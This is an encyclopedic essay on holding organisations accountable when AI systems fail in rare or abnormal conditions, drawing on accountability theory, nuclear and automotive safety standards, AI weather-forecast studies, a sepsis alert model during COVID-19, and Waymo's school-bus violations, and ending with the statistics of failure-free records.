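# Accountability of AI systems in rare and abnormal operating conditions

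## What accountability means and what counts as an abnormal condition

Accountability for AI systems in rare and abnormal operating conditions is a topic in AI governance and safety engineering. It concerns whether a court, a regulator or an injured person can still make someone answer for an AI system when it encounters a situation its makers seldom or never saw, such as a power cut, a failed sensor or an unusual patient. AI systems now drive taxis, read medical scans and advise the operators of industrial plants, and all of them make mistakes. Mistakes in everyday use are frequent enough for people to count them and debate them with data, but there are few figures for unusual conditions, and sometimes nobody has decided beforehand what the system should do.

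Writers on AI mostly take their definition of accountability from public administration. The terms for abnormal conditions come from engineering, especially nuclear power and, more recently, the car industry. The main terms in both fields have several meanings, so they need to be defined first.

### Accountability as a relation

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, whose author counted 113 different conceptions of the term. Research on AI has largely settled on the one that Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may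 face consequences.

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist. The company that runs the taxi is the actor and the transport regulator is the forum. The company hands over data from the car and explains why the car did not brake. The regulator asks whether the data are complete and whether the explanation is good enough, then passes judgment and may suspend the company's permit. If the company had only put out a press release, it would have provided information without being held accountable, because nobody in particular could have questioned the company about it.

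Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as part of the definition of accountability. Without it, an actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be fines, criminal penalties, a ruined reputation or an uncomfortable television appearance, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen obtain redress without any power to punish. Most actors also face several forums at once, each with its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read scans may answer to courts, health inspectors, a medical disciplinary board, elected politicians and patients' groups.

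People also use "accountability" as praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning a willingness to act openly and fairly, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement through which a forum can make an actor answer for its conduct. A company can have either without the other, since a candid company may answer to nobody and a secretive one may face a regulator with subpoena powers. The mechanism matters more for rare failures, because it is easiest to be candid when little has gone wrong.

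Bovens's list of elements has no separate entry for the standard by which the forum judges. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, adds one. Under this framework, an accountability relation requires all of the following: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for calling the actor to explain, and implications that follow. Including standards matters more in abnormal conditions, where the right standard may be unclear. Everyone knows that a taxi should stop at a red light, but they may not know what it should do when the light is out.

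### Responsibility, liability, transparency, safety and trust

Responsibility is the word people most readily use in place of accountability. It can mean a future task that someone has taken on, such as cleaning a car's cameras, or a causal link to something that has already gone wrong. Neither sense requires a forum that can demand an explanation. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet and later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but no one will ever demand an explanation. Managers make a related distinction when they chart who does what on a project, where several people may share responsibility for an activity but only one is accountable for it.

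Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats it as a part of accountability, and it is one of the consequences that a forum can impose. But an insurer can pay the injured cyclist within a month and close the file before anyone has explained why the car did not brake. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that the public may expect after a failure: putting the error right, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that the failure will not happen again. The insurer's payment provides only the compensation. With AI, the guarantee often matters more, because every vehicle in a fleet may run the same software and repeat the same error.

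Transparency helps a forum but cannot replace it. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) describes transparency as passive, a matter of "see for yourself how it works", whereas accountability obliges the actor to come forward and explain how and why. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports a common view among those who follow Bovens, that transparency and explainability are necessary for accountability but not sufficient. A company that publishes all its collision reports is transparent, but it becomes accountable once someone can demand information missing from those reports and penalise the company for refusing.

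Safety concerns how much harm a system does, and a system can do very little harm even if nobody answers for it. Accountability can still improve safety because, as Bovens points out, actors anticipate what a forum will think and adjust their conduct in advance, so questions asked after one event shape policy before the next. It can also make people too cautious. Cranefield and Oren cite work by March and Olsen in which people who knew they might have to account for themselves became more wary of change and took fewer risks. That caution is useful when the right response to an emergency is to stop the car, but it is harmful when the emergency calls for improvisation.

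Trust is an attitude, such as that of a passenger who gets into a driverless taxi and looks at her phone, while trustworthiness is whether the taxi and the company behind it merit that reliance. The two are most likely to differ in abnormal conditions, because people build trust on ordinary trips, which give little evidence of how the taxi will behave in a blackout. Cranefield and Oren report three conditions that Michael Winikoff set for people to come to trust an autonomous system: some form of recourse when a decision hurts them, a system that can explain its behaviour, and testing or verification of its key properties. Only testing or verification bears directly on whether the system merits trust. Recourse comes from the institutions around the system and protects even people who do not trust it. Cranefield and Oren also cite research in which accountability raised trust, partly by signalling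 competence, an effect that is welcome only where the competence exists.

### The system does not answer for itself

When an AI system causes harm, the actor in Bovens's relation is a person or an organisation, so a chatbot's apology for a mistake does not count as accountability. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* lists developers, manufacturers, deployers and users as possible actors. *Follow the Norm* (2026) adds that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, and that users who treat them as persons risk holding the wrong party to account.

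Cranefield and Oren consider what it would take for software agents to give accounts, demand them from one another and learn from the exchange. In their imagined case, robots from several countries deliver aid after an earthquake under one human operator. A supply robot arrives hours late, and the wounded get worse. When the operator questions it, the robot explains that it made way for a rescue and then met an obstacle missing from its map. It says it did not request a new map because its rules allowed a request only when the old one was at least a day out of date. The operator cuts that limit to one hour and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. Some days later several drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician about postponing the maintenance.

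The story shows that software could do useful work in the informing and questioning stages, but it is much less clear that a robot can face consequences. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it may be sanctioned, but this holds only if someone has designed the agent so that sanctions affect its choices. Editing the robot's map rule is a repair, whereas the finding against the operator is a judgement on a person's conduct. Until robots can face consequences, they can provide evidence, but the accountable party has to be someone who can lose money, a licence or a job.

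The remaining question is which party should be held accountable. This is harder to decide with AI than with a hand tool because data suppliers, engineers, managers, installers and operators all shape what the system does. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways in which a forum can deal with it. The forum can treat the organisation as one actor, call only the person at the top, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. He thinks judging individual contributions is the fairest, while treating the organisation as one actor spares the forum from tracing who did what. That makes the corporate approach suitable for large AI developers. It does not work when nobody in the organisation seems to have done anything wrong, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

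### Four questions about a condition

An abnormal condition is a state of the system or its surroundings that departs from normal operation. People often use "abnormal" interchangeably with "rare", "unexpected" and "faulty", but a condition that fits one of these four descriptions may or may not fit the others.

Whether a situation is rare depends on how many trips are considered. One that arises once in a million trips will probably never affect any given passenger, but a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day will encounter it about every ten days, so the fleet's operator should plan for it.

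A condition can count as abnormal if it falls outside the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. A vehicle's ODD typically covers types of road, geography, weather, speed and time of day, and engineers use the same idea for ships, trains and farm robots. The counterpart for a medical device is the range of patients and equipment its supplier intends it for. The manufacturer usually defines the ODD, so it is partly a statement of what the manufacturer is prepared to answer for. Defining an ODD does not enable the system to detect when it is outside it, so a car whose ODD excludes heavy rain also needs a way to detect heavy rain.

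Engineers have long organised safety analysis around finding faults, but an AI system can do harm while every part works exactly as built. An analysis that looks only for faults will miss such hazards. The car industry therefore has two standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 26262 deals with failures of the system and ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise from its performance limits. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases in which the specification is incomplete or a component is not good enough for the situation. The remedies also differ. The software firm itemis points out that a second camera of the same type does not protect against a performance limit, because it has the same weakness as the first.

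A condition was foreseen if someone identified it beforehand and wrote it down, which is a question of fact. Whether someone should have foreseen it is a separate judgement, and the one lawyers argue over. A condition can be foreseeable and still appear in none of the company's documents.

Some engineers use "abnormal" more narrowly. According to the glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), some countries use "abnormal operation" for mild disturbances that are expected during a plant's lifetime. The European Nuclear Society uses "abnormal condition" for a plant that is permitted to keep running with some parts malfunctioning. Both terms cover situations that engineers have already considered and planned for, whereas newspapers use "abnormal" to mean roughly the opposite.

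### How engineers already sort conditions

The nuclear industry has an older and more exacting scheme. Designers sort every event they can postulate at a plant into a few plant states, and they must demonstrate safety differently for each. The IAEA's *Considerations on the Application of the IAEA Safety Requirements* (2016), a technical document on reactor design, gives rough frequencies for these states.

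| Plant state | Expected frequency per year | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | none given | Start-up, full power, refuelling |
| Anticipated operational occurrence | More than 1 in 100 | Loss of power from the grid; one coolant pump stops |
| Design basis accident | 1 in 100 to 1 in a million | A steam line breaks; all main coolant pumps stop |
| Design extension condition, without serious fuel damage | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Grid power and the emergency supply both fail |
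| Design extension condition, with core melt | Less than 1 in a million | Severe damage to the reactor core |

An anticipated occurrence must not significantly damage equipment important to safety. In a design basis accident, the plant must keep any release of radioactive material within acceptable limits, and engineers must show this with deliberately pessimistic calculations. Design extension conditions also have release limits, but engineers can use best estimates to analyse them. The IAEA added design extension conditions to its design requirements in 2012, in a text it had prepared before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and later strengthened several related requirements.

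The frequency bands overlap, and the IAEA presents them as indications rather than rigid limits. Some events, such as the rupture of a large coolant pipe, traditionally count as design basis accidents even though they may be rarer than the band suggests. A plant typically enters a design extension condition when several safety systems fail together. For example, losing grid power is a minor, expected event, but if the emergency generators also fail, the plant is in a station blackout. The IAEA singles out common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for one shared reason, because it can disable backups that appear independent in the design.

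The scheme is useful for accountability because it sets a standard in advance even for events expected less than once in ten thousand years. A company that fails to meet the standard cannot claim that nobody could have said what was required. However, the scheme covers only events that someone has postulated.

ISO 21448 starts from that limit. It divides the scenarios a vehicle might meet into four areas, according to whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Known, harmless scenarios need no further work. For known hazards, according to itemis, engineers improve the function, tighten the specification or restrict where the vehicle may operate. They try to discover unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and driving on real roads. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a guide from a maker of simulation software, gives priority to turning these into known hazards. The fourth area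 contains unknown scenarios that are harmless. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, describes the aim as proving that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

A company can prove its claim about known scenarios by checking a list. Its claim about unknown scenarios is statistical and far harder to support, because they are on no list. The company also has an incentive not to search hard for unknown hazards, since each one it finds creates a duty to act, and if it searches little it can more often say truthfully that it did not know. A forum that asks only what companies knew will reward those that searched less, so it also has to examine how hard they looked.

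Neither scheme replaces the other. The plant states assign each condition a frequency and a required outcome, but they are of little use for conditions nobody imagined. The four areas include such unknown conditions, though they do not set how often a hazard may occur.

### Four cases

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a project in which a drone inspecting an underground mine loses its signal. The engineers expected this because satellite positioning does not work in a mine, so they set out to assure that the drone could retrace its path and land safely by itself.

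The other cases are hypothetical. In the first, two workers carry a large mirror across a road, and an approaching driverless taxi detects only the empty street reflected in it. The taxi's makers had never considered mirrors. In the second, a hospital replaces its scanner with one that the supplier of its scan-reading AI system does not list as supported in the manual. Researchers call this dataset shift, a difference between the data an AI model was built on and the data it receives in use. In the third, a traffic signal loses power as a driverless taxi approaches.

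| Case | Rare? | Outside the ODD? | Something broken? | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone loses signal in a mine | No | No | Yes, the link | Yes |
| Taxi meets a mirror | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scan reader gets a new scanner | No, every patient from then on | Yes | No | Yes, in the manual |
| One taxi, one dark signal | No | No | Yes, the signal | Yes |
| Whole fleet, whole city dark | Yes | No, unless the operator excluded it | Yes, the power supply | Only if someone planned for the fleet |

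The drone is plainly in an abnormal condition, but it is the least troubling case because the engineers had decided what it should do. The mirror case is rare but hardly abnormal, since streets contain workers carrying things and no part of the car or the road has failed. The scanner's condition is a departure from normal on the first morning but routine by the end of the week, so people may stop noticing it. The supplier will point to its manual, and the hospital will have to explain who checked that manual before the scanner arrived.

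The dark signal takes up two rows because the answers depend on how many vehicles it affects. For a single taxi it is an ordinary event. The car can treat the junction as a stop, and if it is unsure it can ask for remote assistance, which is advice from a person elsewhere while the car continues to drive itself. When every signal in a city goes dark, all the cars may ask at once, and staff who easily handle single requests may be unable to handle them all, as happened with Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. This can occur without a fault in any car. In nuclear terms, the event has moved from an anticipated occurrence towards something like a design extension condition, because one cause has affected all the cars and the help they rely on.

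Safety analysis that multiplies the failure rates of separate parts assumes that the parts fail independently, so it will miss linked failures. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues that engineers should drop this assumption and treat AI as a dependent failure mode. That seems right for a fleet with shared software, because a thousand copies of one program may well all make the same bad decision at dark junctions, while a thousand human drivers would make somewhat different decisions, only some of them bad.

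### Why accountability might lapse

A forum needs five things to hold someone to account for an AI system's conduct. Someone must have set a standard beforehand, or the forum is judging by hindsight. The forum needs evidence of how well the system performs, to tell whether putting it into use was reasonable. Someone must have been able to intervene, a record must show what happened, and an identifiable party must answer for the conduct.

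Most of this follows from the definitions. The party is Bovens's actor, which uses the record and the evidence to inform the forum. The political scientist Johan Olsen, in a passage reproduced in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, likewise writes that accountability involves, among other things, establishing facts, assigning causality and applying standards, along with a capacity to punish. A complete list would also include the forum and its powers. The five omit them because abnormal conditions threaten them less, since courts, for example, can still sit when traffic lights fail.

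The ability to intervene is the most debatable of the five. A builder can be accountable for a bridge collapse that nobody could have stopped once it began, because the builder's conduct lies in the design. Similarly, an AI company can be accountable for choices it made years before a failure. The ability to intervene matters when the company justified using the system on the grounds that a person would be watching, but that person had no real chance to act.

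Abnormal conditions weaken each of these. People write standards with normal operation in mind, so there may be no standard for a situation that no one imagined. Rare situations supply little evidence, so any safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its use) has the least support there. The person who might intervene has only seconds to act, or is also receiving calls from a hundred other cars. Records may omit what turned out to matter, since someone chose what to log before knowing what would go wrong. More parties are also involved. After a citywide blackout, the taxi company can blame the electricity supplier, and both can blame the city. On this argument, accountability lapses when it matters most, when the harm is unusual and possibly large.

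As it stands, the argument doesn't fully support its conclusion, because a condition can be weakened without being absent, and the five need not fail together. In the mirror case, the taxi has probably recorded everything and the company is easy to find, but a standard and prior evidence are missing. The citywide blackout comes closer to removing all five conditions at once.

Large failures also draw the attention of forums. Bovens observes that after disasters officials may have to appear before courts and parliamentary committees that would not otherwise have questioned them, so one large failure can bring more questions than many small ones. Whether those questions get useful answers depends on what people prepared before the event. Nuclear designers write down what a plant must achieve in accidents that they expect to happen less than once in a million years. A taxi company could do the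 same for a citywide blackout, at some expense. The argument is strongest where companies and regulators have not done this work.

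## Why average accuracy says little about rare cases

To show how well an AI system performs, companies often cite an average, such as the share of scans read correctly or the number of crashes per million miles. An average describes ordinary use fairly well, but a rare condition barely affects it, so a system can have an excellent average and still fail badly in that condition.

### Accuracy and reliability

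Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right. The error rate within a condition is the share it gets wrong among cases of one kind, such as scans from one make of scanner. Robustness is how well performance holds up when the inputs or surroundings change, for instance when dirt covers part of a camera lens. Engineers define reliability as the probability that something works as it should under stated conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a method for assessing AI components with field data, defines it as the probability that a component behaves correctly in a given situation. A pedestrian detector can therefore be highly accurate overall but unreliable in heavy rain.

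The reason lies in how the average is calculated. Each condition contributes its own error rate, multiplied by its share of the inputs:

overall error rate = (share₁ × error rate₁) + (share₂ × error rate₂) + …

Suppose a model receives a million images, of which 1,000 (0.1%) show a road in fog. It gets every fog image wrong and all the others right, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Another model that gets every fog image right but makes 1,000 mistakes scattered across the other images has the same accuracy. A buyer who sees only that figure cannot tell which model will fail whenever there is fog.

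A high average can also hide regular failures in a large fleet. If a condition arises on one trip in 10,000, a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week encounters it about 50 times a week. If the cars fail in half of those cases, there are 25 failures a week, or 1,300 a year, even though 99.995% of trips have no such failure. After a month or two, the operator can hardly claim the condition was unforeseeable.

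An obvious remedy is to report error rates separately for each condition. Herd and colleagues divide the operational design domain into eight situations, by combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night, and make a separate estimate for each. Each estimate has an uncertainty of W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is usually the number of possible outcomes, here two. The uncertainty is 1 with no observations, 0.5 with two and 0.01 with 198, so readers can see which situations lack evidence. They can still calculate an overall figure by weighting the situations by how often they occur.

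Measuring failure rates separately for each situation helps only if the situations are well chosen. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each one. If a detector fails only on wet roads facing a low sun, and no situation isolates that combination, an average will still hide the failures. But finer divisions soon leave too little data for each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, many of which a company may almost never observe.

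### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Weather forecasting allows an unusually clean test because researchers can remove rare events from a model's training data and then check how it forecasts them. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the historical record.

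The researchers trained five versions of FourCastNet, each on a different set of weather data from 1979 to 2015. The first set was complete. The second left out every sample with very low air pressure anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. The third, a control, left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. The fourth lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five models on each set and tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For the main comparison, they made 5,100 forecasts of 20 storms with each version.

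The models trained without strong storms forecast everyday global weather and weaker cyclones about as well as the other models did, but they failed on strong cyclones. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms reached Category 5 intensity, though about a day late. The models trained without strong storms first forecast that Lee would weaken, and later forecast a Category 3 storm at most. Nothing in their output indicated that these forecasts were wrong. The control models performed well, so the smaller amount of training data cannot explain the failure.

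An engineer comparing these models by their global scores would have had no reason to prefer one to another. The experiment is stronger evidence than a list of bad forecasts because the researchers changed the models' training data while the average score stayed almost the same.

Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms still forecast intensification there, apparently because their training data included similar storms elsewhere. They matched the model trained on all the data on three of 13 storms. Including storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, because those storms form through different physical processes. A developer therefore cannot tell whether the training data cover an event by checking only one measurement, such as pressure, or only one region. Sun and colleagues tested one hazard and one model, which needed little enough computing power to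 train 25 times. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness, but they did not test that.

### Records, misses and false alarms

Later comparisons covered a wider range of extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several AI models with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted as a record any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although the same event was often counted in neighbouring grid cells.

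Most of the AI models beat HRES on temperature overall, and all of them did on wind. But HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models underestimated both how often records occurred and how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. They also tended to be wrong about the same events, so a weather service that uses one AI model as a backup for another may have less protection than it expects. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports a similar reversal for Pangu-Weather, which beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall but did worse on storms that turned suddenly.

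However, the ranking depends on which errors count. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored forecasts for the times when a record actually occurred. That rewards a model for predicting extremes freely, since predicted records that never happen do not lower its score. They also ran a check that selected events by the forecast instead, and HRES still came out ahead. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a study with an author in common, counted both kinds of error for 2022:

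| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES missed the fewest records, while most of the AI models raised fewer false alarms. When Biegert and colleagues used a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, the AI models overtook HRES at longer lead times. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres may well prefer to penalise misses more heavily, since an unnecessary opening does far less harm than an unannounced heatwave. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a disaster, and a weather service can be held accountable for that decision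 only if it makes it openly and in advance.

AI weather models have trouble with record heat partly because they are trained to minimise an average error. If there is a 10% chance of 40°C and a 90% chance of 30°C, the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 31°C, which doesn't show the possible record. Newer AI models produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that two such models did better on record heat over land in 2022 than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, which also produces many forecasts. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models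 still assigned better probabilities to extremes.

Cyclone forecasts have also improved, but unevenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model called FGN located storms better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but tended to underestimate the strongest winds. The paper also compares GenCast with another AI model that had nearly the same global scores. GenCast was clearly better around cyclones, but it underestimated peak winds more than the other model did.

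It would be wrong to conclude that AI models are always worse at extremes. Strong storms remained in the training data in both of these newer studies, so the studies do not show whether the latest models could forecast a kind of storm absent from that data. But they do show that developers can improve performance on rare events once they measure it, which is hard to do when everyone focuses on the global score.

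### When the patients change

The weather studies concern events that are rare in the data. Dataset shift can make a rare condition common or change what familiar signs mean. In the formula above, a shift can alter the shares, the error rates or both. If fog images went from 0.1% of the inputs to 20%, the accuracy of the model that always fails in fog would fall from 99.9% to 80% without any change to the model.

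Many American hospitals used a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, because it was producing spurious alerts. Many more patients now had fevers, and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed since Epic built the model.

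*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. Alerts per patient more than doubled (1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2). We cannot tell from these counts how many alerts were false, since many of the new patients were gravely ill. But staff suddenly had far more alerts to deal with when they had little attention to spare.

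Ross (2022) reported in the health news outlet STAT that Epic had since revised the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it would not have prevented the trouble in 2020, because a model trained on Michigan's 2019 patients would have had no data on the new disease. In Michigan, a committee that oversaw clinical AI limited the harm because it had the authority to switch the model off. Software can help detect such changes, but someone still has to act on its warnings.

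### Waymo and the school buses

A stopped school bus is an ordinary, foreseeable situation. All 50 US states require drivers to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so the standard was clear in advance. Few taxi trips involve a stopped school bus, but a large fleet encounters them constantly. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reported thousands of encounters a week.

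On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to Waymo's account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo had detected the event through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of another car passing a bus in Atlanta. The opening summary of NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the number of vehicles concerned at 2,000.

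Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November. Three days later, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked the company to stay off the roads while pupils were boarding and leaving buses. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, then asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it would file a recall. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district said that Waymo had refused to stay off the roads at those times and had received a 20th citation by 1 December, after the update. When asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record.

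In December the company formally acknowledged a defect by filing a recall covering 3,067 vehicles for the update it had already installed. The violations continued. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January the Austin district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools nine.

A rough calculation shows how little these violations would affect an average. If "thousands" means only 2,000 encounters a week, the fleet had about 40,000 in 20 weeks. With 32 recorded violations, its success rate would be about 99.9%. The true rate may well be lower, because the violations come from only two school districts, while the encounters come from the whole country.

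One of the later incidents had a different cause from the first. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. A count of citations would treat this incident the same as the one on 22 September, though a software update that makes cars stop would not prevent an agent's mistake.

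The federal investigations have not settled what went wrong. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced that it had opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. Most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own case in January and was still working to determine the probable cause in September. It can recommend changes but cannot enforce them (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

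### Is safer on average safe enough?

Waymo's reply to the regulator's investigation rests on the serious argument that, if driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, every month of delay leads to injuries the cars would have prevented. On this view, the injury total already includes rare failures, and focusing on them judges the cars by their worst moments while forgiving people's far more numerous mistakes. Waymo claims 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision, and that the company noted human drivers there had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year.

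The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would count violations per stopped bus encountered on the same streets. The violations also do not appear in the injury figures, because nobody was hit. A car that passes a bus while children are getting off puts them at risk whether or not it hits anyone, so the average injury rate can stay low until a car hits a child.

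Even if the averages are accurate, a driverless fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and more dangerous in rare cases. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, and a driverless fleet making the same trips would injure 20. Five of those 20 would be children at school buses, where human drivers would injure only one. Banning the fleet because of the school bus injuries would still be a mistake, since the fleet would prevent 80 injuries a year overall.

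However, the total does not show who is harmed by the failures. The children at the bus stop did not choose to ride in a driverless taxi, and their risk there has risen fivefold. They may still be safer overall, since they also walk on streets that the fleet has made safer, but somebody would have to count injuries to children separately to find out. Uneven risk is not enough to condemn the fleet, because human driving also puts some people at more risk than others, but a company that knows the risk is uneven owes the people affected an explanation.

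The case for looking beyond the average is stronger when a failure can be corrected, because the company could then run the same fleet without the fault. In the imagined city, correcting the fault would save about four more children a year and keep the fleet's other benefits. Until a correction works, the company could keep its cars away from school buses at certain hours, as the Austin district asked. Such a pause might send some passengers into more dangerous human-driven cars, so its benefit has to be estimated.

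Some failures can be judged partly by comparison with human drivers. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle. She had minor injuries. The company said that its car had slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If that estimate is right, the comparison provides much of what is needed to judge the car's braking, but NHTSA is also asking whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school.

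The same comparison supports letting Waymo operate, but it doesn't explain why cars were still passing school buses after the company had reported a fix, or why the company kept operating at the hours in question. Waymo seems to accept this in its recall statement. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer cited the pedestrian figures and then conceded that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

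## How much evidence a claim about rare failures needs

Reporting failure rates separately for each condition helps when there are failures to count. For the rarest and most serious failures, a company may have counted one or none. If it has counted none, it may offer its clean record as proof of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how long the record is.

### What a clean record proves

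Let p be the probability of failure in one unit of exposure, which may be a mile, an hour or a patient. If the units are independent of one another, the probability of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The next step is to find the value of p at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

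If a car's true failure rate were above 3/n per mile, it would drive n miles without a failure less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For a car with 3 million failure-free miles, that limit is one failure per million miles. The true rate may be much lower, but the mileage alone is not enough evidence to conclude that it is.

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. In aviation, where engineers may aim for no more than one critical failure in a billion hours, the same calculation requires 3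 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Exposure needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| The same death rate in a condition found on 1 mile in 10,000 | 275 million miles in that condition, or 2.75 trillion in all |
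| At most one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours |
| Failure in at most 1 citywide blackout in 20 | About 60 blackouts |

The first two distances come from Kalra and Paddock, and the other rows apply the same rule. The largest, 2.75 trillion miles, is nearly the distance all Americans drive in a year, so no company will collect that many.

The last row has a different unit. Evidence for a claim about blackouts should be counted in blackouts, because the failures of cars caught in the same blackout are linked. A thousand of those cars are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Few cities will have 60 citywide blackouts in a century.

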